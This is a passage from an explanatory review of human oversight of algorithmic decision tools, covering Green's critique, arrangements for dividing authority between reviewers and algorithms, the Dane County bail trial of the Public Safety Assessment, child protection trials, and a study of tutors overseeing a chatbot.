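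Green argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. Institutions usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice its errors, which may be harder than making the predictions themselves. Training helps a little, but trained people still rely too much on automated advice.

The promise of oversight can then do harm, because it reassures the public about tools that shouldn't be in use. It also shifts blame from the people who build and choose a tool to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called it sloppy investigative work. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors had chosen a system that the chief himself admitted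 was wrong 96% of the time.

Green finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling too. The Wisconsin court accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use them if they must never change one.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would require an institution to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. The institution would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be banned. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and whether open, rigorous tests have shown that the algorithm is trustworthy.

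| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

An institution that wants people and software to work together would also have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with practitioners. The institution would keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he examined, including the draft EU AI Act, required testing people and the algorithm together before adoption.

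The public or an elected body would then have to approve the institution's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council must discuss each proposal at a public meeting.

All this takes time and money. A county that can't afford to train its own model may not be able to afford experiments either. Delay also does harm if the algorithm is good, and the practice it would replace probably never had to pass such a test. A vote doesn't guarantee fairness either, since a council may care more about voters who fear crime than about people in jail.

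Another objection is that some reviewers add value. Allegheny's hotline staff caught many wrong scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm. Green mentions the Allegheny result but thinks most of the evidence suggests that reviewers don't add value. These exceptions weaken his general pessimism more than his proposal, because an institution still has to test its reviewers to find out whether they add value.

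They do suggest changing his tests, though. Reviewers in a laboratory can't telephone a client or listen to a worried caller, so laboratory tests will undervalue those whose main advantage is private information. The approval process would therefore need to include a limited trial on real cases before the final vote.

### How good the algorithm has to be

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would be stricter and, with a few exceptions, allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions only if the algorithms were substantially better than human experts. People watch an unreliable machine closely but tend to stop checking one that is nearly always right. The most dangerous tools are therefore those that are good enough for people to trust but still make serious mistakes. Once a tool makes far fewer mistakes than an expert would, it matters much less if nobody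 is checking.

An institution could meet this condition by automating only the part of a decision that software does almost perfectly. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, described such a system. The software would check that a claim was complete, identify the type of accident and compare the claim with 12 million earlier ones. It could approve simple claims but not decline any, so staff would decide the rest. A mistaken approval would cost the corporation money, but the software could not leave an injured person without cover.

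Many tools for predicting behaviour fall far short of this standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools. Given one defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend and one who did not, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges may do no better, so these figures don't show that the tools fail the condition, but they do show that leaving such tools unchecked would be unsafe.

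The condition also does not cover how well a person and a machine decide together. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that an algorithm can outperform judges without improving their decisions when they receive its output as advice.

### Six arrangements

Between full discretion and full automation, an institution has several ways to divide authority.

| Arrangement | Who gains power | Main danger | Evidence |
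|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions at the extremes, with review in the middle | Whoever sets the thresholds | Nobody sees the algorithm's most confident mistakes | In use, mostly for approvals |
| A cap on overrides | The institution | A fault affects more cases than the cap allows | Formal models |
| Second review of every override | Supervisors | Staff avoid overrides | In use, but Green says it needs evaluation |
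| Equal checking of agreements and overrides | Auditors | Too few checks to learn much | Proposed |
| Discretion only for reviewers with a good record | The reviewers who qualify, and whoever measures them | Luck looks like skill | Analysis of past bail decisions |
| Reviewers help set the thresholds | Reviewers as a group | The algorithm repeats their habits | Proposed |

Automating decisions at the extremes of the scale leaves reviewers more time for doubtful cases, but faulty data can push a case to an extreme. If a family's long history fails to load, the family may appear to have had no trouble, and its report will go to the bottom of the scale, where no one reviews it. The agency could guard against this by having staff review a random sample of automatic decisions. It could also follow the New Zealand approach and automate only decisions in the person's favour.

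A cap on overrides gives the institution the guarantee that the worst-case rule for choosing an algorithm requires. But suppose the invented employment office allows 50 overrides per 1,000 job seekers, and a software update deletes the work histories of 120 people. Even if advisers notice all 120 wrong recommendations, they can correct only 50. The office could exempt factual errors from the cap, but advisers might then describe ordinary disagreements as factual errors.

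Second review is easier to justify when there is evidence that overrides are unfair. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that judges rejected software recommendations of probation for low-risk offenders more often when the defendants were Black. Black defendants' jail terms were on average a month longer than those of similar white defendants. Ho, who worked on the study, suggests encouraging judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from the advice. A supervisor's review would force such a pause.

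Reviewing only the overrides can miss most of the errors. Suppose advisers accept 950 recommendations and override 50, and that 10% of the acceptances and 30% of the overrides are wrong. That makes 95 mistaken acceptances and 15 mistaken overrides. Supervisors who check only the overrides can find at most 15 of the 110 mistakes, and they teach advisers to avoid attention by agreeing.

Equal checking is meant to solve this, but it can mean checking equal numbers or equal shares of overrides and agreements. If auditors check 25 cases of each kind, an override is still 19 times as likely to be checked as an agreement. If they check 5% of each kind, advisers have no reason to avoid overrides, but auditors see only two or three overrides per 1,000 job seekers. Checking equal shares is fairer to advisers, and the office could combine results over a year to learn more. The office should also hide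 the adviser's decision from the auditor, who could then decide the case independently and compare the answers.

Reserving discretion for good reviewers is appealing after the bail study, but they can be hard to identify because an adviser's record may be mostly luck. If she makes 50 overrides and 30 are right, an equally good colleague could easily get anywhere from 23 to 37 right by chance. An adviser with difficult clients would look worse still. Once the office takes away someone's discretion, it gets no new evidence about whether she has improved, unless it lets her record what she would have decided.

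The last arrangement gives reviewers a say in the design before they see any cases. Advisers know which clients benefit from a course and could argue openly for a different cut-off. They also have their own interests, such as a lighter workload. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk tool until it matched its officers' habits, which can happen when staff influence the design and the people they detain don't. Job seekers should therefore also take part, and the office should publish the reasons for any change.

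An agency with many offices could compare some of these arrangements directly. It could randomly assign each office to either second review of overrides or equal checking, then have outside auditors judge a sample of decisions from both groups. Randomising whole offices would be better than randomising individual advisers, because advisers in the same office talk to each other.

### A bail trial in Wisconsin

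Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what was, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. They ran it in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county was testing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

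Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors couldn't manipulate them. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

The published results, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), cover the first 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. So the judge agreed with the PSA about 75% of the time after seeing the recommendation, but would have agreed about 70% of the time anyway.

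The trial also partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. The case numbers split defendants at random, so about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them in that group must have received cash bail needlessly. The counts of new crimes in Imai and colleagues' paper illustrate this.

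| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

With the PSA, about 7 more people per 1,000 correctly received a signature bond, so about 7 fewer must have received cash bail needlessly. About 11 fewer received a signature bond and then committed a crime. The judge therefore made nearly 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants, but a simple calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about 70. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and allowed for differences between defendants, found no significant effect on mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

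The trial gives no good evidence that the PSA helped, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. The comparison also assumes that defendants behaved the same whether or not the judge had seen the PSA. And because the same judge decided both kinds of case, what the judge learned from the PSA could have influenced decisions in cases without it, making its effect look smaller.

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

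### The algorithm alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision, but researchers can still learn a good deal from the records about how it would have done. The outcome of a signature bond is known for everyone who received one. It is missing for the only 8% of cases in which the PSA would have given a signature bond and the judge did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that these missing outcomes would allow.

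Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge required it for 25%. Llama 3, a 2024 language model much weaker than current ones, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

Whether the judge or the PSA did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Many people would think a violent crime more than three times as bad as needless bail, and by their standard the trial doesn't show which did better. But the researchers found no weighting, up to 100 to 1 in either direction, at which the data clearly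 favoured the PSA.

This result may differ from that of Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than the algorithm, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with Dane County's actual cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. A more lenient rule might have produced better results from the same scores. The Dane County judge also had the police account of the arrest in every case, and perhaps more chance to learn about the defendant.

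Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine the judge and the PSA, using new crimes as the outcome. Their best rule would show the judge the PSA only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the PSA also included a warning of violence. This would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. A similar rule for when the judge should simply follow the PSA would have reduced the share by only 0.4 points on the most cautious assumptions. In this court, automatic decisions at the high end of the scale would have improved decisions very little.

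Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Detecting small effects requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that its algorithm had raised the share of job seekers in work from 50% to 53%, the invented employment office would need about 4,400 people in each group. A large agency could reach that number in a few months, but a small one would have to run the trial jointly with others.

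### Child protection

In a more encouraging trial, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm's predictions when the workers were deciding which reports to investigate. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the workers had access.

Hospital records are a good test because they measure harm to the child. Allegheny's tool predicts removals from home. Those could rise just because the tool led workers to investigate more families, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they are.

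### Oversight as a daily job

A trial of a few months may also miss what happens when checking an algorithm becomes routine. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the chatbot should have behaved. The researchers sat in on 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

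The tutors found the work manageable but dull. They also doubted it mattered, because they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. They had taken the job to help students, and one said this task was time-consuming for the wrong reasons.

In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the chatbot's instructions, telling it to explain less and give away less of the answer in its hints.

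The filter helped most with boredom, because tutors could look for conversations that interested them. Sharing gave them a sense of community, and they had already been passing anonymised conversations around in private. But a better interface couldn't remove their doubt that their work had any effect, because the chatbot had changed only once in response to their comments.

The study is a poor guide to how a child protection worker would feel, because it covered only eight tutors, three weeks of the new design and a low-stakes subject, statistics homework. It also measured the tutors' experience of the work, so it can't show whether they became better at finding the chatbot's mistakes.

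One of its findings probably does apply to more serious work. The tutors didn't agree on what a good answer was, and one noticed having criticised the chatbot for opposite things in two different conversations. Several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a common standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but that someone in the institution has to choose the standard and take responsibility for the choice.
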